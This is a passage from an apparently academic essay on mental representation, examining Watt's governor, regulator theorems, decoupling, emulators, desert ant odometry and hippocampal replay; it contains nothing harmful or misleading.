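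The case for representation is stronger for the fly's compass. The steering cells combine it with a signal for the fly's goal, so the same compass state can help to cause a left turn or a right turn. No second signal combines with the governor's angle. The desired speed is built into the length of the arms and the shape of the linkage, and each angle gives one valve opening. So the governor's angle probably represents speed in Chemero's sense, but that sense is a weak one.

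### Must a good controller contain a model?

Ramsey is much more willing to count an internal model or map as a representation, because a system can use its structure in place of the thing it stands for. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani finds that psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists cite this theorem, or later versions of it, as proof that brains and robots need models of the world.

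The theorem involves three variables: the state S of the system being regulated, the state R of the regulator, and the outcome Z, which S and R together determine. A regulator is good if it makes Z as predictable as possible, which means minimizing the entropy H(Z). It must also be as simple as possible, which means minimizing H(R | S), the uncertainty about what the regulator will do in a given state of the system. It follows that R is a deterministic function of S, which is all that "model" means here.

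Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild. On cold days, only the heater's high setting brings a room to 20°C. On mild days, the room is at 20°C whether the heater is off or just running its fan. A regulator that uses the high setting on cold days and picks between off and fan by coin toss on mild days keeps the room at 20°C all the time, so the entropy of the room's temperature, H(Z), is zero. But its setting isn't a function of the weather, and the entropy of the setting given the weather, H(R | S), is half a bit. If the regulator always uses the same one of those two settings on mild days, it still works, and its setting becomes a function of the weather.

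The proof works in the same way. When several responses to one state of the system lead to the same outcome, the regulator can always use the same one. So if there is a good regulator, there is also a good one that is a function of S. This doesn't show that *every* good regulator is a function of S, and the regulator with the coin is a counterexample.

The conclusion is also very weak. Thobani imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator holds the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees. A constant counts as a function of the hole's location, so the putter counts as a "model" of where the hole is, even though its angle would be the same wherever the hole was.

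A heater that always kept the room at exactly 50°C would be a perfect regulator by this definition, which requires Z to be predictable but not good.

The theorem doesn't apply to Watt's governor, because the governor isn't good enough. The engine's speed changes a little with the workload, and a device that held the speed constant would do better. Still, when the engine runs steadily at a fixed boiler pressure, the angle of the governor's arms is a function of the workload, so it is a model of the workload in Conant and Ashby's sense. Bechtel and van Gelder, however, were arguing about whether the angle represents the engine's speed.

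### The internal model principle

In the 1970s control theorists developed a more careful family of results, known as the internal model principle. For example, a ship's controller might move a pair of fins to stop the ship from rolling in a regular swell. Once the deck is level, the controller receives no error signal, but the fins must keep moving in time with the swell. The controller therefore has to produce the rhythm itself.

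Thobani discusses a general version by the control theorist W. M. Wonham, which divides the world into a source of disturbances (the swell), a thing to control (the ship) and the controller. It makes four assumptions:

1. The states of the controller and of the thing it controls are functions of the state of the disturbance.
2. Someone who watched the controller's states for long enough, while regulation was perfect, could work out what state the disturbance started in.
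3. The controller succeeds, at least eventually, in keeping everything within a set of good states.
4. While everything is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its present one.

"Model" here means that the controller runs by itself and that each state of the disturbance goes with a different controller state. The first condition is the fourth assumption, so the theorem only has to prove the second condition. Suppose two different states of the swell went with the same controller state. Since the controller runs by itself, it would do the same thing from then on either way. Nobody watching it could tell which state the swell had started in, which contradicts the second assumption.

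The principle is a real result, but it depends mainly on the second and fourth assumptions. Success matters mainly because it allows the controller to run by itself. The principle shows that a controller must mirror the disturbance's states if it runs by itself and still keeps those states distinct. It doesn't show that every successful controller meets both conditions. Watt's governor doesn't, because the spindle drives its arms all the time, even when the speed is exactly right.

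Thobani argues that even this stronger definition of a model is too broad. One counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The height of the ground is the disturbance, the spring is the controller, and the state is good whenever the ground is level. Thobani stipulates that each change in height is half the one before and that the changes stop once they are small enough. The bicycle then meets all four assumptions. The length of the spring mirrors the height of the ground, but only because the ground is pushing on it. The spring doesn't predict anything, and if we took it off the bicycle, we couldn't use it to work out how the ground continues.

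One could strengthen the principle by requiring that the disturbance not affect the controller at all while things are going well. Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach where the waves alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock. The rock contains a natural clock, such as a regular pattern of radioactive emissions. If we count the first wave as tick 0, the later waves match the rock's states as follows.

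| Where the rock is | Even tick | Odd tick |
|---|---|---|
| On the beach | High wave | Low wave |
| On the seabed | Low wave | High wave |

If we group the two "high" combinations together and the two "low" ones together, the rock's states match the waves exactly without further contact, but the rock isn't a model of the waves.

Thobani gives two reasons for this. The first is that we had to know about the waves to group the rock's states, and without that knowledge we might need an infinitely long list. This isn't very convincing for waves as regular as these, because anyone who could count the ticks could use the short rule in the table. The second, much stronger reason is that the rock doesn't *use* the correspondence to do anything. Thobani concludes that a model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behavior. If that is right, these theorems can't show that a controller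 has a model, because neither requires anything to use the correspondence.

### A model in the eye of the observer

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial-life researchers have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. They prove that one can still always *interpret* a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment.

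Their theorem assumes much less than the earlier ones. An agent and its environment change in discrete steps, without randomness. At each step the agent's state determines its action, and what it then senses helps determine its next state. An observer chooses a "good set" of combinations of agent and environment states. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a *regulating set*, which the system never leaves once it is inside.

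A very simple thermostat shows how this works. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then switches the heater on if the room is at 19°C or below, switches it off at 21°C or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. Suppose that the observer counts 19 to 21°C as good. If the heater is on and the room is at 19°C, the system goes through four combinations:

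on at 19 → on at 20 → off at 21 → off at 20 → on at 19

These four combinations are a regulating set. We use it to attribute beliefs to the thermostat by looking up which temperatures go with each state of the heater. "On" goes with 19 and 20°C, so when the heater is on, we interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at one of those temperatures. When the heater is off, we interpret it as believing that the room is at 20 or 21°C.

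The beliefs also have to change sensibly. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20°C, left the heater on for a step and then sensed that the room was warm could conclude that it was now at 21°C. The thermostat's new belief is that the room is at 20 or 21°C. This is vaguer but consistent, and the vagueness is acceptable because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget. Their theorem states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when it has an interpretation of this kind on which it always believes its goal is being met. The "model" is the environment as the agent supposedly takes it to be, together with these changing beliefs about its state.

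The theorem covers Watt's governor, at least if we describe it in small steps and count a range of speeds as good. But it also covers a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, whatever happens around the door. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the doorstop's model trivial. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. Virgo and colleagues have no method yet for removing the trivial parts of an interpretation, so we can't use the theorem to measure how far the governor is from the doorstop. The governor's model is clearly less trivial, since different arm angles go with different sets of engine conditions.

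If we choose the largest possible regulating set, each belief consists of exactly those environmental states from which the system will go on succeeding. This is close to Papineau's teleosemantic rule that a belief's content is the condition that guarantees success. Beliefs defined this way can also be mistaken. If the heater is on when the room is already at 21°C, the thermostat's belief is false, and the room is too warm at the next step.

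### Whose content is it?

Virgo and colleagues insist that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. The observer has to decide what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it is managing to do it. Different decisions give the same thermostat different beliefs:

| Temperatures the observer counts as good | Regulating set | Belief when on | Belief when off |
|---|---|---|---|
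| 19 to 21°C | The only one | 19 or 20°C | 20 or 21°C |
| 18 to 22°C | The largest | 18 to 21°C | 19 to 22°C |
| 18 to 22°C | The smallest | 19 or 20°C | 20 or 21°C |

The inside of the thermostat is the same in every row. Virgo and colleagues say that the question of which interpretation is correct either makes no sense or is about something outside the system, such as what its designer intended.

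If they are right, the theorem guarantees only that an observer can describe a good regulator *as if* it had beliefs. It can't show that a state has content of its own. Someone who thinks the governor represents speed believes that the angle would be about speed even if nobody had ever described it that way. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't help prove that brains must contain models.

But the observer may have less freedom than Virgo and colleagues suggest. They say that the good set a biologist chooses for an organism can stand in for knowledge or a hypothesis about the organism's evolutionary history. Such a hypothesis can be true or false. If Shea is right that selection and learning give a system its task functions, then some good sets are correct and others are mistakes, just as it would be a mistake to say that a heart is for making noise. Virgo and colleagues mention a similar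 possibility, letting the good set consist of all the states in which the system still exists.

Fixing the goal in this way wouldn't settle what the thermostat believes, since the last two rows of the table share a goal but differ in belief. We could insist on the largest regulating set because it includes every situation in which the system would succeed. We could also favor the smallest, because it contains only the situations that a thermostat already running normally will meet. The theorem doesn't determine which set to use, but history might. Millikan and Shea both look at the circumstances in which a state actually helped a system succeed, and these may be much narrower than all the circumstances in which it would.

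## Decoupling from the object, from the response and from the controller

The engine is always driving the arms of Watt's governor, and the arms are always adjusting the valve. Some philosophers think the arms' angle therefore doesn't represent the engine's speed, because a representation has to be *decoupled* from something. But they use the word in different senses, and a state can be decoupled in one sense but not in the others.

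### Three senses of the word

A state is decoupled *from its object* if it can still perform its function when the object is absent. *The middle distance* (2019) explains this with an example from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. An ordinary sunflower turns with the sun only while sunlight reaches it, whereas Smith's imaginary "super-sunflower" keeps turning when the sun is hidden. The sun moves about 15° an hour, so after two hours of cloud an ordinary sunflower would be about 30° behind, while the super-sunflower would still roughly face the sun. Smith thought genuine intentionality grows out of this ability. But whatever keeps the super-sunflower turning constantly produces that one effect and no other.

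A state is decoupled *from a response* if it can serve many responses instead of one. Kim Sterelny, in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), applies the term to states that track something in the world without having the function of producing any particular behavior. A simple example is the metal strip in a thermostat with a switch for winter and summer. At 25°C the strip bends by the same amount in both seasons, but in winter this turns the heater off and in summer it turns the air conditioner on. The strip's bend always depends on the room's temperature and always controls one machine or the other.

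A state is decoupled *from the controller* if it can run without driving behavior at the time. If we unplug the heater from an ordinary thermostat, the strip still bends with the temperature but no longer controls anything. In 1999 the philosophers Andy Clark and Rick Grush discussed a more interesting case, *emulators*, which are internal models that receive a copy of a motor command and predict the resulting sensory input. The lecture slides *Computational Thinkers*, which follow their argument, describe a simulated robot that learns to predict its next view from its present view and its own commands. The robot can then block its visual input, switch off its walking and keep issuing commands, and the emulator produces the views the robot would get by walking around an object.

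| Example | Works without its object | Serves several responses | Runs without driving behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-sunflower | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat with a seasonal switch | No | Yes | No |
| Thermostat with its heater unplugged | No | No | Yes |
| Robot imagining a walk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watt's governor | No | No | No |

All of these differ from physical separation. Pezzulo and Sims (2021), in *Modelling ourselves*, distinguish between the idea that a representation is a variable inside a system, separate from what it represents outside, and the idea that the system can use the representation before an event or in the event's absence. For example, the governor's arms are physically separate from the flywheel, but they can't do anything useful without it.

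### Snakes, cats and chimpanzees

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed the first sense for animals in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* (1995). He calls a representation *cued* if it stands for something in the present situation, or if something in a recent situation triggered it. A cat that hears a crunching sound in a closet has a cued representation of a mouse. A *detached* representation needs no such trigger. His example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips its leaves and comes back to fish for termites with it. No stick was present when the chimpanzee set out, so something inside the animal must have stood for one.

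The chimpanzee doesn't quite fit the definition, because the sight of the termite hill may well have triggered its representation of a stick. Its case still differs from the cat's, because a crunching sound is evidence of a mouse, whereas a termite hill isn't evidence of a stick. That difference seems a better test of detachment than how recent the trigger was. Gärdenfors accepts that detachment comes in degrees, with no sharp boundary.

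Gärdenfors also compares how snakes and cats hunt. A snake strikes at a mouse by sight or by sensing its heat, tracks the wounded mouse by smell, and finds its head by touch to swallow it. If the mouse dies in front of the snake's eyes, the snake still follows the scent trail. A cat combines what it sees, hears and smells, and will wait outside a hole for a mouse it can't perceive. On this view, the snake has no single state that stands for the mouse.

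The comparison is mainly about inputs, since several senses feed one state in the cat, while Sterelny's decoupling is about outputs. The two often go together, but a burglar alarm can combine a camera, a microphone and a pressure pad and still only ring a bell.

### The argument from standing in

The philosopher John Haugeland gave the best-known reason for requiring decoupling from the object. Plants that follow the sun needn't represent it, Haugeland wrote in a passage quoted in *representing plants* (2017), because "the tracking can be guided directly by the sun itself". If a thing isn't always present, something else can stand in for it and guide behavior in its place, and that stand-in is a representation. We can turn this into an argument against the governor:

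1. A representation stands in for something.
2. Nothing needs a stand-in while the thing itself is guiding the system.
3. So a state in constant contact with its object doesn't represent it.

The argument has worse problems, but its conclusion also doesn't strictly follow, because a system may have something it doesn't need. For example, someone who could find the station by following the signs may still be using a map.

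The first premise suits maps better than gauges. A fuel gauge's needle is useful only because it stays causally connected to the fuel, yet Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, lists fuel gauges beside maps as things we ordinarily recognize as representations. One could reply that the needle stands in for the fuel because the driver can't see into the tank. That is reasonable, but it also supports counting the governor's arms as representations. As Bechtel pointed out, the flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so the valve depends on the arms as the driver depends on the needle.

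The second premise depends on what "guiding" means. Sunlight bends a plant's stem indirectly, by affecting some cells that then affect others. If the sun counts as guiding the plant only when there are no states in between, it doesn't guide the plant, and nothing outside an animal guides the animal's brain either. If states in between are allowed, we still need a reason to think that they don't represent the sun, but the premise just assumes that they don't.

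Haugeland's defenders do have a good reason to think that representation explains more when its object is absent. While a system is in contact with the object, a chain of causes from the object to the movement can often explain what the system does, as it can for the governor. When the object is absent, there is no such chain at the time. But this doesn't show that there is no representation while contact lasts.

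If something stands in for a thing that doesn't exist, it may be unclear what it stands in for. Haugeland's answer, in a footnote quoted in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, is that the content of a representation is the object as the representation presents it, and that this object may be merely possible. So if a monkey jumps for an imaginary branch, its state is about a possible branch.

### Looking at a chair

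A person looking at a chair is in constant contact with it. If only absent things could be represented, they wouldn't represent the chair until they shut their eyes and remembered it. Even stranger, someone who mistook crumpled paper for a cat would be in a state that has content because it is wrong, and that would have had none if there had been a cat.

Gärdenfors avoids the problem by treating cued representations as representations. The thing represented can be present the whole time, as long as the animal adds something to the information its senses deliver. A creature that simply moves toward light adds nothing, but a bird that sees an object as food adds an assumption that may be false, namely that it can swallow the object.

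A more common response is to weaken the requirement, so that a state needn't actually be apart from its object as long as it *could* still function if it were. Gładziejewski takes this position. Human perception meets the weaker requirement if Grush is right that perceiving and imagining use the same emulators. The emulator forms expectations and helps interpret sensory input during perception, and runs without that input during imagery. The state a person is in when looking at the chair could then also occur, and be useful, with no chair there.

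"Could" here has to mean that the system itself can put the state to good use while the object is absent. If it were enough for the state to occur without its object, the governor would pass the test, because someone can prop up its arms while the engine is slow, and so would any state that can misrepresent. If it were enough that somebody could take the machine apart, everything would pass.

Even then, it isn't obvious why an ability should matter when the system isn't using it. Suppose two frogs have identical circuits from eye to tongue, but one of them can also run its circuit with no insect there, to practice aiming. Both frogs now snap at a fly. The same events happen in both circuits, and the snaps succeed or fail for the same reasons, so it would be odd if the signal were about a fly in only one of them. The second frog can do more with its signal, which is worth noting, but that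 doesn't seem to determine whether the signal has content.

### Tasks that seem to need a representation

Another way to defend representations is to look for tasks that an animal couldn't do without them. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing*, called such tasks "representation-hungry". They were replying to people who had concluded from the governor and insect-like robots that minds can do without representations. Something in the surroundings guides each of these systems from moment to moment, so their success is weak evidence that representations are unnecessary for tasks without such a guide.

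Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* distinguishes two kinds of representation-hungry task. In one, the target is *absent*, meaning that no usable signal from it reaches the animal, as when someone plans tomorrow's coffee. In the other, the target is *abstract*, meaning that signals from it reach the animal but have nothing simple in common. The pope's possessions are abstract in this sense, because a ring, a robe and a staff look nothing alike and the light they reflect doesn't reveal who owns them.

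Clark and Toribio give the example of macaques. A high-ranking female often decides a fight, and she tends to support monkeys that groom her. Other monkeys therefore avoid fighting those they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming is over. It looks as though each monkey must have kept a record of who groomed whom.

Clark and Toribio said only that nobody had yet explained such behavior without representations. Facchin stresses that they never meant to prove representations necessary. He replies that their challenge wrongly assumes the information an animal needs is missing from its surroundings, when it is usually available there. This could be true of some of the macaques' behavior, if a monkey with a powerful friend carries itself differently. That can be tested, at least in principle. If two monkeys behave alike and an observer avoids only the one it has seen grooming, the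 difference must be in the observer.

A difference inside the observer isn't necessarily a representation, though. Gärdenfors gives the example of a squirrel that stores food for a winter still months away. If we fill its stores, it keeps gathering until the urge passes. Natural selection shaped that urge to suit winter, and nothing in the squirrel needs to represent winter. So behavior that suits something absent doesn't guarantee a detached representation of it. A better sign is that the behavior changes when the animal gets new information about the absent thing, as the macaques' behavior does when they see a new grooming partner.

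Clark (2005) later found a second gap in the argument. In *Beyond the Flesh*, he points out that people often think about absent things by working with things that are present. Someone designing a barn door can draw it and lay a small stick across the drawing to see where a strut might go. The door doesn't exist yet, but the designer is still looking at physical things and moving them about. The stand-in is on the table instead of in the head, which suggests that some tasks need a stand-in but not an *internal* one.

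An experiment that Clark describes bears on the second sense of decoupling. Judy DeLoache had children aged two and three watch while someone hid a toy in a model of a room, then told them that a real toy was in the same place in the real room. The children did better with a flat picture than with the model, and better with the model when it was behind glass. DeLoache's explanation was that the more things a child can do with an object, the harder it is to treat the object as a symbol. Perhaps a state inside an animal that triggers its response too readily is similarly hard to use for anything else.

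### Rowlands's list and the emulator

Mark Rowlands applied the idea of decoupling to movements of the body. The review of *Body Language* (2006) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out Rowlands's five conditions. To represent something, a state or movement must:

1. carry information about it;
2. have the function of tracking it, or of letting the organism do something by tracking it;
3. be capable of misrepresenting it;
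4. belong to a more general system of representation;
5. be decouplable from it.

Rowlands argued that some bodily movements meet all five conditions. One example is the way people's fingers move into position to catch a fast ball. Another is the eye movements in Alfred Yarbus's experiments, where people looked at a painting and their eyes took different paths depending on the question they had to answer. When they had to judge the ages of the people in the painting, they looked mostly at the faces. People don't decide to make each eye movement individually, but the movements depend on both the picture and the task.

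The first four conditions look much like Chemero's test, and the governor can meet them. So only the fifth can exclude the governor, and Rowlands's own examples have the most trouble meeting that one. Rowlands says that a catcher can show later how they caught the ball, when there is no ball. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the later demonstration is a different act with a different purpose. The demonstration may involve a representation, but that doesn't establish whether the original movement did.

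The review makes the same objection to Clark and Grush, who held that an emulator is decoupled even during ordinary action because it predicts a state of the body that hasn't happened yet. But predicting where a ball will be in a second requires information about where the ball is now. The emulator is part of the action and depends on the same contact as the rest of the action. If someone runs it off-line to imagine a catch, it no longer helps to control an actual catch.

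The objection seems right about emulators that only work during action. *Computational Thinkers* more or less concedes this, noting that a model always running just ahead of action might only carry information about the movement without standing in for it. The objection is weaker against an emulator that works both during action and in imagination. Its states have the same relations to one another in both cases, which is why practice in imagination can improve a real catch.

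### Maps inside a machine

Gładziejewski identifies the features that make a paper map a representation and looks for them in mechanisms. On this account, a representation resembles the structure of what it represents and guides action because of that resemblance. It is also decouplable, and the system can detect when the representation is wrong.

The main example is a toy car that drives along an S-shaped track. The car has an S-shaped groove inside it, and a rudder moves along the groove and turns the steering wheel. The car gets through because the groove has the same shape as the track. A car with a groove of a different shape will crash. The content of that groove is the track on which the car would have succeeded, and its error is the mismatch between that track and the one the car is actually on.

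The first two conditions aren't enough, because a key also works by matching the shape of a lock, and nobody thinks the key represents the lock. Gładziejewski therefore adds decouplability, which comes in two strengths. A state is *weakly* decouplable if it can guide action while neither it nor the part that uses it has any causal connection with the object. The groove meets this condition, since the track touches the car's wheels but not the groove or the steering wheel. A state is *strongly* decouplable if it can guide action while the whole system is out of contact with the object. This requires a more complex car, with a miniature car and track inside it, so that it can try out several grooves before it sets off.

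This car could also detect its own errors. It might count how often it bumps into the sides of the track and, after too many bumps, stop and choose another groove. Or it could compare the distances its sensors measure with those it predicted using the miniature car. With either method, the mistake makes a difference to the car and not just to someone watching, which Wu found missing from simpler cases.

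The governor doesn't meet these standards, because its arms can guide the valve properly only while the spindle is driving them. But Gładziejewski offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient for something to be clearly similar to a map, not as a definition of representation. Something that fails one of them may still represent in another way, as a fuel gauge does.

Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, doubts that map-like representations are special. Once we spell out the conditions for being an internal map and for being a detector, Morgan argues, anything that meets one set meets the other. The governor's arms illustrate this fairly well. They detect speed, and because the order of their angles matches the order of the speeds, they could also count as a very simple map. Morgan adds that such representations occur in plants, and thinks they seem distinctively mental only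 because people confuse them with the models we use in memory and imagination.

If that is correct, running off-line distinguishes mental models from the representations that plants have. Requiring it of every representation would then be a mistake, though it might still be a reasonable requirement for having a mind.

### Disconnecting the governor

We have been asking whether a state must be decoupled to represent. We can also ask whether decoupling is *enough*, and the governor gives a clear test. Suppose the spindle is making 60 turns a minute and the arms are at 34°. Someone removes the pin that joins the arms to the valve and clamps the valve where it is. The arms still rise and fall with the engine's speed, but they no longer control anything.

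The equation for the arms hasn't changed. If extra looms slow the spindle to 56 turns, the arms will settle at 18°. If someone disconnects enough looms for it to reach 65, they will settle at 45°. The angle may even carry *more* information about speed than before, because the speed now varies more. Suppose the working governor kept the spindle at one of 4 equally likely speeds, and without it the spindle is equally likely to be at any of 16, from 55 to 70 turns. Each speed has its own angle, so the angle used to carry 2 bits about speed and now carries 4.

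On the simplest kind of indicator theory, a state represents whatever it indicates, so the loose arms still represent speed. Dretske's final account also requires that the state has come to control a movement because of what it indicates. The arms' angle used to control the valve for that reason, but it no longer controls anything.

If a representation needs a consumer, whether the angle still represents anything depends on what makes something a consumer. For Gładziejewski, a part is a consumer because of what it currently does in the mechanism. The valve no longer responds to the arms, so there is no consumer and no representation. Millikan instead looks at what the part is for. The linkage and valve still have the function of responding to the arms, although they can't do it at the moment, so the angle still carries meaning.

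Theories of selected function lead to the same conclusion as Millikan's here, if we let Watt's design stand in for natural selection. *Teleosemantics* defines representations as states whose biological function is to guide behavior in ways that suit some condition. A state can have that function without performing it. But if someone had built a spindle with loose arms purely as an ornament, the angle of the arms would never have had that function, so it would represent nothing.

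Clark and Grush would deny that the loose arms represent speed. The arms no longer drive behavior, but their angle still depends on the spindle's speed as closely as before, and nothing uses them in place of the speed. A speed that the engine only *might* reach can't put them at 45°.

| What the theory requires | Working governor | Disconnected governor | Ornament with loose arms |
|---|---|---|---|
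| Indication alone | Represents | Represents | Represents |
| A consumer that uses the state now | Represents | Doesn't | Doesn't |
| A selected or designed function | Represents | Represents | Doesn't |
| A stand-in usable off-line (Clark and Grush) | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't |

The theories differ on almost everything in this table, but under all of them, pulling out the pin to disconnect the arms never makes the arms represent speed if they didn't already. It either makes no difference to what they represent or takes content away.

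### Adding a planner

Now suppose the mill gets a mechanical planner that decides how many more looms to connect. The valve is still clamped, each extra loom slows the spindle by 3 turns a minute, and the looms need a speed of at least 56 turns a minute. The first version of the planner reads the angle of the loose arms. At 45° the speed is 65, so the planner connects three more looms and the speed falls to 56.

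The angle again has a user, the planner. If the arms jam at 45° while the spindle is making 60 turns, the planner will still connect three looms, the speed will drop to 51, and the looms won't run properly. The planner is working as designed, but the angle doesn't match the speed. So on theories that require a present consumer, the angle now represents speed. The same holds even for the ornament's arms if someone attaches the planner to them, and the designer's purpose gives them a function too. But the angle is still in constant contact with the spindle, and Clark and Grush would say that we have only built another controller, one that adjusts looms instead of steam.

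The second version has a model engine with its own spindle and arms, and a brake for each loom the planner might connect. The planner uses the angle of the real arms to set the model's starting speed, then applies one brake at a time until the model's arms hang straight down. If the model starts at 65 turns, three brakes slow it to 56, with its arms at 18°. A fourth slows it to 53 and the arms drop to 0°, so the planner removes that brake and connects three looms.

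During the test, the model's arms move without moving anything in the mill, and they show what the real engine would do with looms that aren't yet connected. This is what Clark and Grush asked for. The model can also be wrong in a new way. If its brakes are worn and each slows it by only 2 turns, its arms won't hang down until the sixth brake is applied. The planner will then connect five looms, and the real spindle will slow to 50.

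The second version is also harder to explain with a theory based on indication alone. The arms' position at 0° is the most useful one in the test, because it stops the planner from connecting a fourth loom. Yet if the planner works, the real engine never reaches the speed this position stands for. The arms do indicate the model's own speed, but the planner needs to get the real engine's speed right. To explain why the position is about the real engine, we have to mention what the planner does with the result.

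If we remove the planner and leave the model running on a shelf, with something else working its brakes, its arms will go through the same angles. The model is now even more cut off from the mill's engine than before. Someone who thinks content depends on history might still say that it represents the engine, because that is what it was for. But if a toymaker had built an identical device for a child, with no planner or mill in mind, it would be a small engine that didn't represent the mill's engine.

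## Internal activity that runs while its object is absent

Like the mill's imaginary planner, real animals have internal states that keep working while the things they concern are out of reach. A desert ant keeps a record of the way home when it can't see its nest. The human brain seems to predict what a moving arm will feel before the sensation arrives. In a resting rat, cells in the hippocampus fire in an order that traces a path the rat isn't walking. For each state, we can ask whether it is separate from its object, from a fixed response and from the controller.

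### The desert ant's record of the way home

The Saharan ant *Cataglyphis fortis* wanders in search of food and then runs straight back to its nest, often across ground with no landmarks. It finds its way by path integration, which means continually combining the directions and distances it has walked. If it has gone 30 m east and 40 m north, its nest is 50 m away, roughly to the southwest. The ant gets the directions from the sky, but for a long time nobody knew how it measured distance.

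In 2006 biologists trained ants to walk 10 m along a straight channel from their nest to a feeder. They then caught ants at the feeder and moved them to a parallel channel. The ants ran steadily in the homeward direction, turned around sharply, and began pacing back and forth as they do when looking for the nest entrance. They searched at a median distance of 10.2 m. The nest wasn't there, so no cue from it could have made them stop where they did.

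To find out whether the ants measured distance by their steps, the biologists changed the length of some ants' legs at the feeder. They glued pig-bristle stilts to the legs of 25 ants and cut the legs of another 25 to stumps.

| Legs | Search distance when legs changed at the feeder | Search distance when both journeys used the changed legs |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.3 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

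The second column of distances comes from the same ants a day or more later, after they had walked out from the nest on their new legs. They were then about as accurate as normal ants, so the earlier errors came from the change of legs between the outward and return journeys, not from clumsiness.

The ants can't have been timing their walk either. Normal ants walked at 0.31 m/s and took about 33 seconds to cover 10.2 m. Ants on stilts walked slightly slower, at 0.29 m/s, so they would have gone only 9.5 m in that time.

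Step counting doesn't fit the results perfectly, though. Strides on stilts were about 14% longer than normal, which should have taken the ants to about 11.6 m. Faster ants take longer strides, and the biologists got a prediction of 14.25 m by assuming that the ants ran at 0.48 m/s, well above the average speed they measured. *The desert ant odometer* (2007) describes a mechanism that takes account of stride length and walking speed, so "step counter" is only a loose description.

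Millikan and Shea would both have reason to say that the ant's record represents the distance to the nest, because strides helped earlier ants get home only because they matched that distance. On that reading, an ant searching at 15 m is wrong about the distance. One could instead say that the record is about strides, in which case the ants on stilts made no mistake.

The record is clearly separate from the nest. Like the fly's heading signal in darkness, it can follow the animal's own movements. It is less separate from a response, because in these experiments it only guides the run home and determines where the search begins. But it doesn't set off the run by itself. The biologists released an ant only after it had accepted food, usually a biscuit crumb, because this showed that it was ready to go home.

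The ant also builds up the record on its way out, before using it to guide the trip home, so the record is somewhat independent of the controller. But these experiments don't show that an ant can go through a journey in its head while standing still.

### Correcting an arm before feedback arrives

*Computational Thinkers* uses timing to argue for emulators, which predict sensory input from copies of motor commands. Feedback from the muscles and joints supposedly takes at least 200 to 500 milliseconds to become usable, yet people correct a reaching movement within its first 70 milliseconds, so the corrections must depend on something faster.

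The first figure is too high to be a minimum for all feedback. A suddenly stretched arm muscle responds by reflex within about 20 to 50 milliseconds, and between about 50 and 100 milliseconds the response can already depend on what the person is trying to do. Some corrections at 70 milliseconds could therefore be responses to feedback. But even a short delay is a problem for fast movements, since a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm in 100 milliseconds.

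Grush's emulator can make up for the delay. Suppose the latest feedback is 100 milliseconds old and shows the hand 20 cm from where it started. The emulator calculates that the commands sent since then should have moved the hand another 10 cm. The controller can then correct the movement as if feedback had shown the hand at 30 cm. When the real feedback arrives, the system can use any difference from the prediction to improve the emulator. UC San Diego's *Representation in Information Processing Theories* calls this "pseudo-closed-loop control", because the feedback comes from a model of the arm.

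Changes in grip are better evidence for prediction than the 70-millisecond corrections. Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, point out that people tighten their grip just before lifting an object, and also when a saltshaker they are shaking is most likely to slip. Feedback about a force can't explain a response that comes before the force.

Recordings from the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, fit the same idea. In cats tracking a moving target, some cells responded as if the target were still visible even when researchers briefly switched it off. In monkeys, other cells tracked the difference between predicted and actual sensations. Thomson and Piccinini leave open how detailed the underlying model is. A simple list of which sensation follows which command might be enough for some of these tasks.

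A copy of a command can have its usual effect when no movement follows. Some cells in the superior colliculus, a region that helps direct the eyes, respond to moving things but go quiet when the animal moves its own eyes. This keeps the animal from being distracted by motion it has caused. If researchers paralyze the eye muscles, the cells still go quiet when the brain sends the command, even though the eyes stay still.

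The brain could also run an emulator without moving the body if it kept the commands from reaching the muscles, much as the robot simulated walking around an object. Each predicted state would then become the starting point for the next prediction. Work from UC San Diego compares this to trying out chess moves on a second board.

The evidence that people do this is less direct. *Computational Thinkers* notes that the cerebellum is active during mental imagery. Imagery might use the emulator that controls real movements, or it might use other circuits in the same region. A better test would be to disrupt the suspected emulator while people imagine practicing a movement, and see whether their real movements still improve.

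Grush calls a state a representation only if the system can use it off-line, and uses "presentation" for states that carry information about their target. A suggestion from UC San Diego is that a goal specification would then presumably not count as a representation, since it isn't part of the emulator. That seems wrong, or at least a strange use of the word. A signal for where the hand should end up is about something that hasn't happened yet, so it is about as separate from its object as a state can be.

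### What place cells do when a rat stops

Each *place cell* in a rat's hippocampus fires mainly when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings, so as the rat runs down a corridor, its place cells fire in a particular order. When the rat rests or sleeps, they sometimes fire in that order again, which neuroscientists call *replay*. According to *Is there a pilot in the brain?*, a replay takes about 50 to 100 milliseconds. A five-second run would be replayed at least 50 times faster than it happened.

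Replay often comes with a *sharp-wave ripple*, a brief burst of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus. *The hippocampus as a generative model* reports that the sequences during ripples can go beyond anything the rat has experienced. They occur while the rat is away from the places concerned and are separate from its ongoing movement, but it is much harder to establish what the rat uses them for.

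### Planning or storing memories

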